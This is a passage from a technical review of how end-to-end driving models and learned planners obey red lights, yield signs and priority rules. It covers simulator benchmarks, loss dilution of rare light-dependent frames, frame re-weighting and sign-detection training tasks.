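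The intervals for TransFuser v6 and SimLingo overlap too much to tell which model obeys traffic lights better. It is also unclear whether work zones and jaywalkers made either model worse at obeying lights, because there is no matching count for these models on ordinary Bench2Drive routes.

These rates also understate how often the models run the red lights they meet, because the denominators include routes where the car never meets one. None of these papers reports how often the car met a red light. If it did on only 50 of the Safe2Drive routes, SimLingo would have run a red light on 12% of those routes, compared with 6% of all routes.

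The finding about daylight is especially uncertain. If the nine violations had fallen on routes at random, seven or more would have landed on the 34 clear-day routes only about 1% of the time. But both models drove the same routes, so one awkward junction could account for two of the nine. Each route also ran in only one type of weather (34 on a clear day, 33 in fog at dusk and 33 on a stormy night), so the clear-day routes may have contained more red lights. TransFuser v6 also got stuck on 39% of the foggy routes, against 32% of the clear ones, and a stuck car may never reach the light.

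Both models sometimes run red lights in good visibility, so better sensors for fog and darkness would not eliminate the problem. We cannot tell from the counts whether a model overlooked the light, linked it to the wrong lane, or recognised it and drove on anyway.

Showing that a model reliably stops at red lights would take far more driving than Bench2Drive includes. If a model encounters N red lights and runs none, the 95% upper confidence limit on its violation rate is about 3/N. Showing that it runs fewer than one red light in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 red lights without a violation. Even if every Bench2Drive route had a red light, that would mean driving the whole benchmark about 14 times.

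Rates per 100 km have the same weakness. The 220 routes average about 150 metres, so one pass over the benchmark covers roughly 33 km, and a single extra violation adds about 3 to the rate per 100 km. Results also vary between training runs. Nguyen and colleagues trained each version of TransFuser v6 three times from different random starting points, and one version's success rate had a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points, or about 8 routes. Fang and colleagues tested only one trained copy of TrajWAM, once, on the full set.

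### Short routes on familiar ground

A 150-metre route usually has room for only one junction, so the model gets few chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model runs 1% of the red lights it meets. On a route with one red light, it has a 99% chance of finishing without running a red light. On a long city drive with 40 red lights, that chance is 67%.

TransFuser v6's driving score falls on longer routes. It drops from 95 to 62 on Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about 2 km. The score of the program it learned from also drops, from 97 to 73, so part of the fall probably comes from the multiplying penalties and the difficulty of the routes. On 20 routes of about 12 km in Town13, a CARLA town held out of its training data, TransFuser v6 scores 3.5.

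Red lights are probably not the main cause of this fall. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) found that most infractions by an earlier TransFuser model on the Leaderboard's long routes were collisions. They add that many of the timeouts and blocked cars in such tests follow from a collision. A team can therefore raise its driving score more by avoiding crashes than by obeying lights, which may help explain why so few papers count red-light violations.

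Models also score higher in towns they were trained on, and the towns in Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2 appear in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues measured this effect for Town13 by training a second copy of the model with that town included. Its distance-corrected score was 14.7, compared with 4.0 for the copy trained without it.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) argue in *Fail2Drive* that CARLA benchmarks typically reuse the training scenarios, so a good score may reflect memorization. They built pairs of routes in the same place with the same traffic, one with a standard CARLA scenario and the other with a single change to that scenario. Across seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes.

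In one of their changes, they covered stop signs with textures such as snow or stickers and compared how often four of the stronger models failed CARLA's stop-sign check. Three of the models were unaffected. SimLingo failed in 33% of the scenarios, up from 6% with clean signs. It still responded to the signs but stopped too far from the line, outside the zone that the check covers. Most of the rise therefore reflects where the car stopped rather than whether it stopped, and a car that stops early has arguably done what the sign is for. The car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model fails the German stop rule for a similar reason.

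Bench2Drive's own software also distorts the results. Most end-to-end models output a path, which a separate controller turns into steering and braking. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that the default controller often discards the model's steering and aims the car at the next point on the route instead, in some scenarios in more than half of all frames. When they switched this off and reran ten of the routes, the driving score of VAD, a model similar to UniAD, stayed at 52, but UniAD's fell from 53 to 20, so the controller had accounted for more than half of UniAD's score on these routes.

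The substitution affects steering but not braking, so it does not make a model run a light or stop at one, but it does change which lights the model reaches. A model that would have drifted off the road on its own reaches the junction with the controller's help, and the benchmark counts any violations there. With the fault corrected, the same model might record fewer red-light violations only because it crashes or gets stuck earlier. A fair comparison would count violations per red light reached.

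Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also tested a "driver" that ignores all its sensors, travels at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the next point on the route. It therefore cannot stop for red lights. Its driving score on the ten routes was 49, within five points of UniAD and VAD under the default controller, and it finished two of the ten without an infraction.

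## How learned models behave at yield signs and unsignalled crossings

CARLA has no checker for yield signs, so researchers cannot count a model's failures to yield as they count red-light violations. The most detailed measurements come from TrafficSignBench, where each scene tests one sign and a checker written for that sign records whether the car broke its rule. The benchmark gives planners the roads, cars and signs as data.

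### How TrafficSignBench tests a sign

Smirnova and colleagues wrote checkers for 34 traffic signs. Three of these only end a restriction that another sign began, and three side-road signs mean the same thing at differently shaped junctions, so there are 29 types of scene. Six types test priority at roundabouts, crosswalks and junctions without lights. The others test speed limits (4 types), obstacles and reserved lanes (8), and streets or turns that a sign forbids or requires (11).

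The road layouts are from real roads in Moscow. Each type has 20 test maps that do not appear in the training scenes, and each map has 10 variants that differ in features such as starting speed and traffic density. There are 5,800 test scenes in total, of which 1,200 are about priority.

At a yield sign, the simulator releases a convoy on the main road just as the tested car arrives. At a crosswalk, some pedestrians arrive late or in several groups, so a planner that waits for one person and then sets off may encounter another.

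The main score is SCD ("Sign Compliance × Destination"). A run succeeds only if the car obeys the tested sign and reaches its destination. A car that pulls out in front of the convoy and arrives safely fails, as does one that waits at the line forever. The overall SCD is the unweighted average success rate over the 29 types.

### Planners without access to the rules

The eight standard planners had overall SCDs between 2.9% and 9.0%. The table shows four of them, followed by three planners that had the rules in some form.

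| Planner | Reached destination | Collided | SCD, priority signs | SCD, all signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (coded car-following) | 66.4% | 21.0% | 14.6% | 7.2% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 67.9% | 27.5% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 73.7% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| PlanT-2 (imitation learning) | 56.1% | 43.3% | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2, retrained on rule-obeying drives | 74.8% | 12.0% | 57.2% | 72.3% |
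| PlanT-2 with coded sign rules | 70.7% | 28.5% | 82.6% | 67.3% |
| CaRL with coded sign rules | 81.3% | 13.0% | 80.6% | 80.0% |

CaRL reached its destination more often than any other standard planner and had the lowest SCD of all. Judged only on arrivals and collisions, it would have been one of the best.

The standard planners had no explicit access to the rules, so the top half of the table does not prove that learned planners cannot follow signs. A planner that does not know which road has priority can give way only by luck. In many of the routing scenes, the shortest route uses a street that a sign forbids, and a planner that cannot use the sign has no reason to take a longer one. Most of the standard planners scored exactly zero on routing, which makes up 11 of the 29 types and so 38% of the overall score.

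IDM, which has no learned parts, also failed. It scored 7.2%, higher than any of the three learned planners, so the failure is not specific to learning. These planners lacked the rule. When Smirnova and colleagues added code that forces a planner to take actions such as braking hard before the stop line, PlanT-2's score on priority signs rose from 5.8% to 82.6% with its network unchanged.

Nor do the results apply to end-to-end models, since no planner had to find a sign in a camera image.

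A planner with no sign information can still pass some priority scenes, for example by approaching so slowly that the convoy has gone by. Slower planners tended to score better on priority, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between driving efficiency (essentially speed) and priority SCD across the eight standard planners and the retrained PlanT-2. That figure is only a rough guide because five of these nine planners are versions of IDM.

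### Teaching the signs to PlanT-2

To test whether a planner can learn the rules, Smirnova and colleagues retrained PlanT-2 on drives that obeyed them. They ran all eight planners with coded sign rules on the 23,200 training scenes and kept only runs that obeyed the sign and reached the destination. For each scene they kept at most the best two, ranked by a score that combines speed and comfort but weights speed more heavily. At yield signs, this ranking may favour the drives that waited least. The selection produced 36,828 example drives.

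PlanT-2 also needed signs as input. Its list of objects gained entries for signs, and an extra entry recorded the sign currently in force, because a speed limit still applies after the car has passed the sign. These changes made the network only 0.4% larger. Training gave extra weight to moments when a sign required a decision and limited the share of the data from any one family of signs.

Overall SCD rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. The best planner with coded rules reached 80.0%, so imitation achieved most of what coded rules provide. The gains were uneven. The retrained planner scored 96.2% on speed signs and 90.8% on obstacles, where it beat every planner with coded rules. On priority signs it scored 57.2%, about 25 points below the same network with the rule coded on top.

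Smirnova and colleagues then tested whether the planner was using the signs. They reran it on 580 of the test scenes with the signs still at the roadside but their types withheld. SCD fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. If the planner had only become more careful in general, withholding the sign types should have made little difference.

The group average understates how much the planner depended on being given the identity of priority signs. The 120 priority scenes in this experiment include 20 at crosswalks, where the planner always obeyed with or without the sign's identity, presumably because the road markings and pedestrians were enough. In the remaining scenes, about 100 at junctions and roundabouts, it obeyed in roughly 66 when given the sign's identity and in about 2 without it.

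The planner always received the signs' identity during training, so removing it also gave the planner an unfamiliar input. The drop shows that this planner relies on the signs, but a planner trained without them might have learned other ways to compensate.

### Two counts that do not match

Smirnova and colleagues report that the retrained PlanT-2 obeys the sign 96.6% of the time in their audit of failures, which covers all 5,800 test scenes, and 90.3% of the time in their experiment on sign identity, which uses one of the ten variants of each map. Both figures measure obedience regardless of whether the model reaches its destination.

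| Outcome | Audit (5,800 scenes) | Sign-identity experiment (580 scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the sign and arrived | 71.9% | 72.8% |
| Obeyed the sign but did not arrive | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| Broke the sign's rule | 3.4% | 9.7% |

The audit found 198 violations, so a tenth of the scenes should contain about 20. The experiment found about 56, and chance is not a good explanation for the difference. The share of successful runs is nearly the same in both, so the counts differ in how they classify the failures. One possible cause is runs in which the car crashes or gets stuck before finishing the manoeuvre. Smirnova and colleagues note that nobody can be certain whether the car would have obeyed the rule in those runs.

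A stricter definition in the experiment cannot fully explain why its figures differ from the audit's, because the experiment found higher compliance at crosswalks, 100% against about 81% in the audit. If the true rate were 81%, a planner would obey in all 20 scenes only about 1.5% of the time. The two sets of figures may come from different runs. The audit's 71.9% also differs slightly from the 72.3% in the main results, although the two should be equal because every type has the same number of test scenes.

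The difference between the audit and the experiment matters most for priority signs. Even if all 198 violations in the audit had happened in the 1,200 priority scenes, the planner would have obeyed the sign in at least 83% of them, compared with 71% in the experiment. According to the audit, most failures at priority signs are cars that obeyed the sign and then crashed or got stuck, but according to the experiment, most are cars that broke the rule. Smirnova and colleagues rely on the audit when they conclude that the remaining failures are mainly about navigation.

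Poor navigation clearly causes many of the failures for some signs. With one of the signs that prescribe a direction, the planner obeyed every time but succeeded in only 36% of scenes, because it collided in 37.5% and left the road in 28.5%.

### Why giving way is the hardest rule to learn

In both counts, the planner broke priority rules most often. In the audit, compliance was about 81% at both crosswalks and roundabouts. These two of the 29 types accounted for 36% of all violations, and the other 27 averaged about 98% compliance.

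When a driver has to give way, the right action depends on what other people will do in the next few seconds, whereas with a speed limit it depends on a number on a sign. Suppose a van on the main road is 60 metres away and slowing slightly. If its driver is about to turn into the side road, the waiting car may be able to go, but if the driver is only easing off before a bend, the car has to wait. The two scenes look the same until the van signals or starts to turn.

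According to *Unifying Decision-Making and Trajectory-Planning in Unsignalized Intersections Using Time-Varying Potential Fields* (2026), the planner must decide whether the area where the paths cross will be free in time, while knowing the other drivers' intentions only in part. If three other cars could each leave the junction by any of three exits, there are 27 combinations, and in some of them the tested car may go.

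Driving data often doesn't show why a driver gave way. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* that most of this data comes from the sensors of a single car, which cannot detect everything that the drivers around it react to. If a bus hides a cyclist from the recording car, another driver who stops for that cyclist appears in the data to have stopped for no reason.

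Compliance with yield signs is also hard to measure, because a car that slows down may be avoiding a crash rather than obeying the sign. If a side-road car slows when it is on course to hit a main-road car, it might have slowed just the same had it been on the main road. To tell the difference, a researcher has to keep the traffic fixed and change the sign. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports one such experiment with planners trained by self-play, in which a stop line changed who gave way in only one of 63 staged conflicts. None of the conflicts ended in a collision.

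By this standard the retrained PlanT-2 does respond to the sign, since it almost never gave way at junctions without information identifying the sign. But it may not have learned to judge gaps. The convoy sets off whenever the tested car arrives, so a planner that treated every yield sign as a stop sign would score well. A driver who stops at a yield sign on an empty road breaks no rule but has misunderstood the sign, and TrafficSignBench does not penalise this. A fuller test would include scenes where the right action is to drive on.

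### Simulated traffic that does not give way

Learned traffic simulators are also relevant to this problem. They are networks trained on recorded traffic to move all the cars in a scene, so that a self-driving car encounters realistic traffic in simulation. Like PlanT-2, they use structured data and mostly learn by imitation.

Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, compared two learned simulators with SUMO, an older simulator with hand-written right-of-way rules. In one scene with a stop sign on a side road, the learned simulator TrafficBots generated a car that turned left out of the side road without stopping while a car on the main road was turning left into it, so both were in the junction at once.

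The second example, from a learned simulator called SMART, took place at traffic lights. Opposing queues began to move at the same time, the cars turning left did not wait for oncoming cars going straight, and several collided. In another scene, SUMO's cars came to a complete stop at an all-way stop junction even when no one else was entering it.

Liang chose both failures as illustrations, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. Over 60 seconds of simulation, the collision rate was 25% for TrafficBots, 0.35% for SMART and 0.47% for SUMO. SMART collided about as rarely as SUMO, which uses coded rules, despite the left-turning cars. A model can yield poorly and still have a low collision rate, because in most conflicts somebody brakes.

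Wang and colleagues checked four learned simulators for traffic violations of any kind and found at least one in 33% to 39% of scenes. Replays of real recorded traffic had violations in 20.7% of scenes, either because real drivers break rules or because the checker raises false alarms. These totals do not separate failures to yield from other violations.

SUMO's obedience to traffic rules makes it less realistic. It scored 0.65 for resemblance to real traffic, against 0.75 for SMART on the same benchmark, and Liang notes that it cannot reproduce habits such as edging forward to signal an intention. Human drivers often do this at junctions.

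### Tests with cameras

The "Give Way" routes in Bench2Drive, a benchmark for end-to-end driving models, do not test behaviour at yield signs. They cover only two situations (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024). In one, an emergency vehicle comes up from behind and the car has to let it pass. In the other, an oncoming vehicle strays into the car's lane while the car is about to turn right, and the car has to move over.

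Each situation has five routes, ten in all, so a model's score on the group moves in steps of 10 percentage points. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) later compared models in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* and reported scores from 0% to 60%. Their own model scored highest, with 6 of the 10 routes (95% Wilson interval 31% to 83%). The full-size version of UniAD scored 30% in the original paper and 10% in the later one, a difference of two routes.

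Bench2Drive's default controller often overrides the model's steering, and Aghajanzadeh and colleagues warn that it can suppress a sharp swerve. A model may need to swerve sharply to move aside for an oncoming vehicle, so the controller could be the cause of a failure on those five routes.

Junctions without a traffic light where a car has to give way to crossing traffic are in two other groups, "Merging" and "Traffic Sign". "Merging" also includes motorway exits and leaving a parking space, and "Traffic Sign" also includes red lights, green lights and pedestrians. Huang and colleagues' model succeeded on 35% of the merging routes and 44% of the traffic-sign routes. Newer models do much better overall, but as with red lights, a group score does not show why a route failed.

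The simulated junctions in *DriveE2E*, by Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), are closer to real ones. The team rebuilt 15 Beijing junctions in CARLA and filled them with 800 traffic scenes recorded by roadside cameras, which see cars that a single vehicle's sensors would miss. They trained several end-to-end models by imitation and sorted the test scenes by what the car had to do.

| Model | Success when competing with other vehicles | Success at red-light stops |
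|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 40.6% | 100% |
| TCP-traj | 25.0% | 88.9% |
| VAD | 38.9% | 22.7% |
| MomAD | 19.4% | 18.2% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that stopping at a red light is easier than dealing with other road users. The results for UniAD and TCP-traj fit that conclusion, but VAD did worse at red lights and MomAD did about equally poorly at both. The samples are also small. VAD's figures, for example, match 14 successes in 36 scenes with other road users and 5 in 22 at red lights.

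DriveE2E replays the other traffic exactly as the cameras recorded it, so no other driver brakes for the tested car. This makes the test harsher than a real road in some ways. If the tested car pulls into a gap that would have been safe only because a real driver slowed down, it gets hit. Hesitation can also lead to a crash. In one scene, VAD drove so slowly while competing for a lane that a car from behind ran into it, whereas a human driver in that car would probably have slowed down. DriveE2E counts a run as successful if the car finishes the route without a collision or a recorded violation, and it has no scene type for yield signs.

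Research on pedestrian priority is a little more advanced. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a camera-based model with feedback from a program that encodes parts of the UK's Highway Code, including priority rules for pedestrians and cyclists at crossings and for pedestrians on a road the car is turning into. The model's pass rate on rule checks rose from 92.9% to 97.6%, and it broke none of the priority rules in the test samples.

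Dagda and colleagues ran that test on single moments from recorded CARLA drives, without having the model drive. For each moment, they prompted the model for an action and calculated where it would take the car a moment later. The model passed the priority check if the car began to slow down when it should, but the check did not cover whether the car then stopped. A second vision-language model detected waiting pedestrians from the image, so a pedestrian it missed would not have triggered the check.

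There appears to be no published closed-loop test of whether camera-based driving models obey yield signs. Such a test could build on Bench2Drive's training recordings, which already label yield signs and the area where each applies, and on TrafficSignBench's method for timing the traffic. CARLA would still need a checker that records when the car makes another vehicle brake.

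## Why a small, rare signal gets lost in training

PlanT-2 learned to obey most signs after Smirnova and colleagues gave it the signs as entries in a list. An end-to-end model gets no such list, so it has to find the lamp in the camera image, keep that information through dozens of layers and link the lamp to the correct lane. Training usually pushes it to do this mainly by penalizing the distance between its planned path and the recorded one.

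### A few pixels among half a million

In a camera image of 480 × 960 pixels that covers 60 degrees from side to side, a lamp 30 cm across and 50 metres away is about 5 pixels wide and fills roughly 20 of the 460,800 pixels. A typical image network shrinks the picture in stages until each cell of its final grid represents a block of 32 × 32 pixels. The lamp takes up about 2% of one block, and the rest is sky, pole or building.

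Many networks shrink the grid further by averaging neighbouring cells. If one cell in a block of 16 responds to the red lamp with a value of 1 and the others with 0, the average is about 0.06, which is easy to lose among the responses to cars and kerbs. Taking the maximum of the block would keep the 1.

Some networks average the whole grid into a single list of numbers. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger pointed out that this averaging, used in an earlier TransFuser, discards where things are. They replaced it with an attention mechanism that lets the planner use individual cells. Route completion rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with fixed objects fell by about half. The gain they measured was in steering, but position also matters for lights because it helps to show which lane a lamp belongs to.

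Wildi, Alahi and Visser (2023), in *Training traffic light behavior with end-to-end learning*, tested whether finer detail helps with lights. Their model drives in the CARLA simulator using one front camera. It learned by copying a second network, whose input image already had red lights, cars and road marked. They trained three versions on the same data, without adding a training task about lights. The table gives red lights run per hour of driving, averaged over three levels of traffic.

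| Version | Training town, familiar weather | Training town, new weather | New town, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.1 | 17.0 | 22.2 |
| With averages of the final, coarse grid at several scales | 4.5 | 17.5 | 15.1 |
| With the finer grids from earlier layers | 1.9 | 1.2 | 10.6 |

The second version uses only the final grid, so it cannot recover detail that earlier layers dropped. Its gain disappeared when the weather changed, and its figure for the new town is too low because the car often got stuck before reaching a light. The third version kept most of its gain in new weather but still ran about ten lights an hour in a new town.

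But a planner can do better with less detail. BevAD drove better when Holtz and colleagues compressed its planner's overhead grid, with a driving score of 82.6 on Bench2Drive. When they built a coarse grid directly from the images, the score was only 72.2. The network apparently needed the detail to process the images, but the planner did better with a summary. The compression merged cells using learned weights, so it could avoid diluting a small signal as a plain average does.

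### How the average error hides the light

The three versions that Wildi and colleagues trained had similar errors on held-out data, but in the training town the original ran about ten times as many red lights as the best one. Rare mistakes have little effect on an average, whether it is computed in training or in an open-loop test.

Suppose that in 1% of recorded frames the traffic light is the only reason to stop, with no braking car ahead or other cue in the scene. A model that uses the lights is off by 0.5 metres in every frame. A second model ignores the lights, so it runs them in those frames and is off by 5 metres there. If it is off by 0.5 metres in all other frames, its average error is 0.545 metres, only 4.5 centimetres more than the first model's.

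Training could remove those 4.5 centimetres by building a reliable lamp detector and linking it to braking. It could also lower the average error by the same amount by making the path about 4.5 centimetres more accurate in the other 99% of frames, and nearly all the data pushes the model that way. If the loss is the absolute error, each frame's gradient with respect to the planned path is the same size however large the mistake, so the light-dependent frames supply only 1% of the total.

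With squared error, a 5-metre mistake counts 100 times as much as a half-metre one, so the 1% of frames make up about half of the second model's loss (0.25 out of 0.4975). This weakens the dilution argument considerably, but squared error does not solve the problem by itself. Wildi and colleagues describe their loss as a mean squared error, and the original version of their model still ran 15 to 25 red lights an hour.

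The loss also determines what a network does when it cannot tell red from green. The path that minimises squared error is the mean of the paths that drivers took in similar scenes, so the car slows down whatever the colour. The path that minimises absolute error is the median, so if most drivers had a green light, the car drives through.

Jaeger and colleagues observed this in-between behaviour in TransFuser. The program it copied used only four target speeds (0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h), but TransFuser's speeds covered the whole range up to 29. In one case it approached a green light at about 20 km/h, which they attribute to the chance that the light might turn red. This hesitation was partly useful, because collisions with vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre when they made the model commit to the most likely of the four speeds.

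Real driving data has the same imbalance as the invented example. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) analysed a large set of recordings used to train a model that combines camera images with a small language model. About 41% of the frames show a traffic light, and in 38% a light is relevant to the car. Hard braking occurs in about 1.5% of frames and pulling away from rest in 2.8%. Frames in which a light changes what the driver does are therefore rare, even though lights are common. In most other frames with a light, the car is probably already waiting, following another car or driving through on green.

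### Several lamps, only one of which applies

A driver going straight at a large junction may have a green light while a red arrow is lit above the left-turn lane. The recording then shows the car driving on with a red light in full view. A network trained only on recorded paths has to learn from many such cases that a light's position and shape determine whether it applies to the car.

Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when a program ignores which lane a traffic light controls. They took the paths that VAD planned for nuScenes, a set of recorded real drives, and added a rule that stops the car for any red light within 30 metres. Three seconds ahead, the distance from the recorded path grew from 1.05 to 1.43 metres, and the collision rate rose from 0.41% to 0.76%. When the rule considered only lights for the car's own lane, the collision rate fell to 0.35%, but the distance was 1.07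 metres, still no closer to the human driver's path than without the rule. One likely reason is that a driver 30 metres from a red light is often still rolling towards the line.

Modular systems use a map to find which light applies to which lane. Without a map, a program can pick the largest and topmost light in the image, but such assumptions often fail at complex junctions, according to *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025). *One Perception, All Maneuvers* (2026) reports that most recognition methods output the individual lights, or a general estimate of which ones are relevant, but not whether the car may turn left, go straight or turn right, so the planner needs another step to work that out.

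Networks can also learn the links from images, usually by scoring each pair of lane and light separately. *Is Endpoint Matching All You Need for Lane Topology Reasoning?* (2026) describes how this can produce inconsistent links for neighbouring lanes. Suppose two neighbouring lanes lead up to the same red light, and the network gives one pair a score of 0.6 and the other 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, it links the light to the first lane but not the second. The paper groups the lanes that enter the junction from the same side and uses the group's score to correct each lane's score.

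### Training a network to find lights and signs

If the recorded path provides too weak a training signal, researchers can train the network on the lights directly. This requires labels, which driving datasets seldom include. Zhang and colleagues found traffic lights or regulatory signs in 59% of the training scenes in nuScenes and 65% of the test scenes in NavSim. For nuScenes they could use labels from a separate project, OpenLane-V2, and Bench2Drive includes its own labels. NavSim had none, so they trained a detector on OpenLane-V2 and used its output as labels. In 100 frames that they labelled by hand, the detector found 92% of the 1,126 lights and signs, and 92% of its detections were correct.

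The detector could not be trained with two common methods of varying training images. Mirroring an image turns a "no left turn" sign into "no right turn", and shifting its colours can change the apparent state of a light. An end-to-end model trained on such images would presumably have the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues then made two additions to existing end-to-end models. The first is a training task in which the network locates each light and sign and classifies it as one of four light states or nine kinds of sign. The loss weights this task about as heavily as the other extra tasks, such as detecting vehicles. The second is a small network that predicts which lights and signs govern the car's lane and where the lane leads. A program writes the prediction as a sentence, for example that a red light controls the lane and the lane continues straight, and a language model converts the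 sentence into numbers for the planner.

On Bench2Drive, VAD received both additions, and its driving score rose from 42.3 to 56.4. DriveTransformer already had a training task for lights and signs, so it received only the sentence about lanes, and its score rose from 63.5 to 68.3. This second result is therefore evidence only for lane association. Success rates rose from 15% to 21% for VAD and from 35% to 40% for DriveTransformer. Both models also drove more slowly relative to the surrounding traffic, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as less aggressive driving.

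To find out which parts of the detection task mattered, they trained several versions of the planner LTF and tested them on the second version of NavSim:

| What LTF learned about lights and signs | Total score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.1 |
| Lights and signs as extra classes in its existing map task | 24.3 |
| Position, but not type | 26.2 |
| Position and type, lights only | 26.7 |
| Position and type, lights and signs | 28.9 |

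The map task assigns a class, such as road, to every cell of an overhead grid. Hardly any cells contain a light or a sign, so the other cells dominate the average loss and dilute the signal, as also happens in the path loss. Adding the light and sign classes made the planner slightly worse.

Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by giving lights and signs a separate output and using a focal loss, which shrinks the contribution of cells the network already predicts correctly. The focal loss usually multiplies a cell's ordinary loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. This cuts the loss to 0.01% of its original value at p = 0.99, but only to 81% at p = 0.1. With these two changes, the score was 26.1. Using max pooling instead of average pooling, and attaching the result directly to the planner's overhead grid, brought it to 28.9.

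The version that learned positions without types gained 1.1 points, compared with 3.8 for the full version, so most of the benefit came from learning what the lights and signs mean rather than from having an extra task. The lights-only version gained 1.6 points, so signs mattered as well. Zhang and colleagues give one score per version and don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

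None of these scores shows how many fewer red lights the models ran. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains on the first version of NavSim mainly to fewer collisions and less driving off the road, and that version's score has no term for traffic lights. On the second version, LTF's traffic-light score was already close to the maximum. Their Bench2Drive results do not list red-light violations separately, so VAD's 14 extra points could come from stopping at lights, from fewer crashes for other reasons, or both.

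In one NavSim example, the light is green and LTF's path drifts sideways. The retrained planner detects the green lights and a sign for going straight, and keeps to its lane. Detecting lights and signs seems to help with ordinary lane-keeping too, which would explain gains unrelated to stopping.

Overall scores can also fall when compliance improves. In *DriveZero* (2026), a training change that cut red-light violations from 3.88% to 2.03% lowered all six overall scores, which do not include traffic lights.

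### Whether more data is the cure

Collecting more of the same driving does not change the proportion of light-dependent frames. In the invented example, they are 1% of the data whether there are one million frames or ten million, and the gap between the two models stays at 4.5 centimetres. More data can still help because it contains a wider variety of lights. Also, once the error in ordinary frames stops falling, most of the remaining possible improvement is in the rare frames.

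Holtz and colleagues trained BevAD on five datasets, each about twice the size of the one before, and its success rate on Bench2Drive rose each time. The gains slowed after about 8,000 training scenes for a version that outputs a single plan, but showed no sign of levelling off for a version that draws its plan from a learned range of possible ones. With additional routes, the success rate rose from 61% to 75% on the "Traffic Sign" group and from 47% to 77% on the "Give Way" group.

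The model trained on the additional routes ran a red light in 19% of its failed runs. SimLingo, which trained on the smaller set of routes, succeeded on 82% of the "Traffic Sign" group, so the amount of data is not the only factor. In one of BevAD's test drives, the planner's attention was strongly focused on the traffic light, but the car still ran it. The image layers had preserved the signal in that case, but it did not determine the plan. Holtz and colleagues suspect that the planner had learned to rely on misleading cues.

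Many frames of recorded driving add little to training. A car that waits 30 seconds at a red light, recorded at 10 frames per second, produces 300 nearly identical frames, and only a few around the braking and the change to green contain anything new. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) found that they could shrink a CARLA dataset without losing important information by checking whether each frame's training target differed from those of the frames before it. Their model had the best Bench2Drive result at the time.

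### Giving the decisive frames more weight

Another remedy is to give the rare frames more weight. If each light-dependent frame in the invented example counts ten times, the model that ignores lights has a weighted average error of 0.91 metres, while the other model stays at 0.5 metres. The gap grows from 4.5 to 41 centimetres.

In *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving*, Antonelo, Couto and colleagues (2025) estimated how common each combination of steering and acceleration was in their CARLA demonstrations and weighted each frame by the inverse. Driving straight at constant speed got the lowest weight, and pulling away after a light turned green got the highest. They trained on only eight routes and tested in a town the model had never driven in. The unweighted model ran 3.08 red lights per kilometre there and scored 34, while the weighted one ran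 none and scored 98.

This is the clearest effect of re-weighting on red lights, but the set-up was unusually easy. The towns had no other traffic, and the model received an overhead picture from the simulator that already showed the state of the lights. The experiment therefore shows that weighting can correct dilution in the loss, but not that it can recover a lamp the image layers have lost.

Rarity is also an imprecise measure of importance. Sharp turns are rare too, and a driver who slows early for a red light may never brake hard. Zimmerlin and colleagues concluded that developers working with complex datasets should not weight frames by simple criteria such as class frequency. Antonelo and colleagues may have reached a different conclusion because they used empty towns, a much easier CARLA task.

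Sudhakar and colleagues used more specific triggers on their real recordings. They gave a frame extra weight if the driver was about to brake hard, lose more than 30% of the car's speed or pull away from rest, among other conditions. The maximum weight was 15. If every hard-braking frame had that weight and all others had a weight of 1, hard-braking frames would make up about 19% of the total weight instead of 1.5%. The researchers then rescaled the weights to average 1 so that training would not take larger steps overall.

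They combined this with a task in which the network has to output the state of the relevant light and the position of the stop line. Each model planned a path from recorded frames without driving:

| Version | Path crosses the line at red | Plans a stop at green | Speed error at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.82 m/s |
| Extra task only | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.77 m/s |
| Extra task and re-weighting | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.71 m/s |

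Adding the weights to the extra task did not reduce red-light crossings further. Sudhakar and colleagues did not run these tests on re-weighting alone, so its effect on compliance is unknown. Re-weighting made the planned paths more accurate, but by about as much in frames without a light as in frames with one. Models trained with the extra task, with or without the weights, also planned more unnecessary stops at green.

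The extra task's output matched the light colour reported by the car's own perception system in about 94% of cases, but the share of paths that crossed the line at red fell by only half a percentage point. As with BevAD's attention to the light, the network contained the information, but the planned path did not always reflect it.

A third way to choose the frames is to look for the model's mistakes. *CARE-Drive* (2026) doubles the weight of a scene, before rescaling, if the model's path scored worse than the recorded one in the previous round of training. The score comes from NavSim's first version, which has no term for traffic lights, so running a red light would not by itself increase the scene's weight.

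## How models learn to follow other cues instead of the light

A model can run a red light even when its network has detected the light, as BevAD did in one test drive. The planner may have learned to follow other cues instead. When an expert stops for a red light, the car in front is often braking too, the expert's own speed is already falling, and the brake was already on a moment earlier. Each of these cues predicts the next action almost as well as the light does and is easier to detect than a lamp a few pixels wide.

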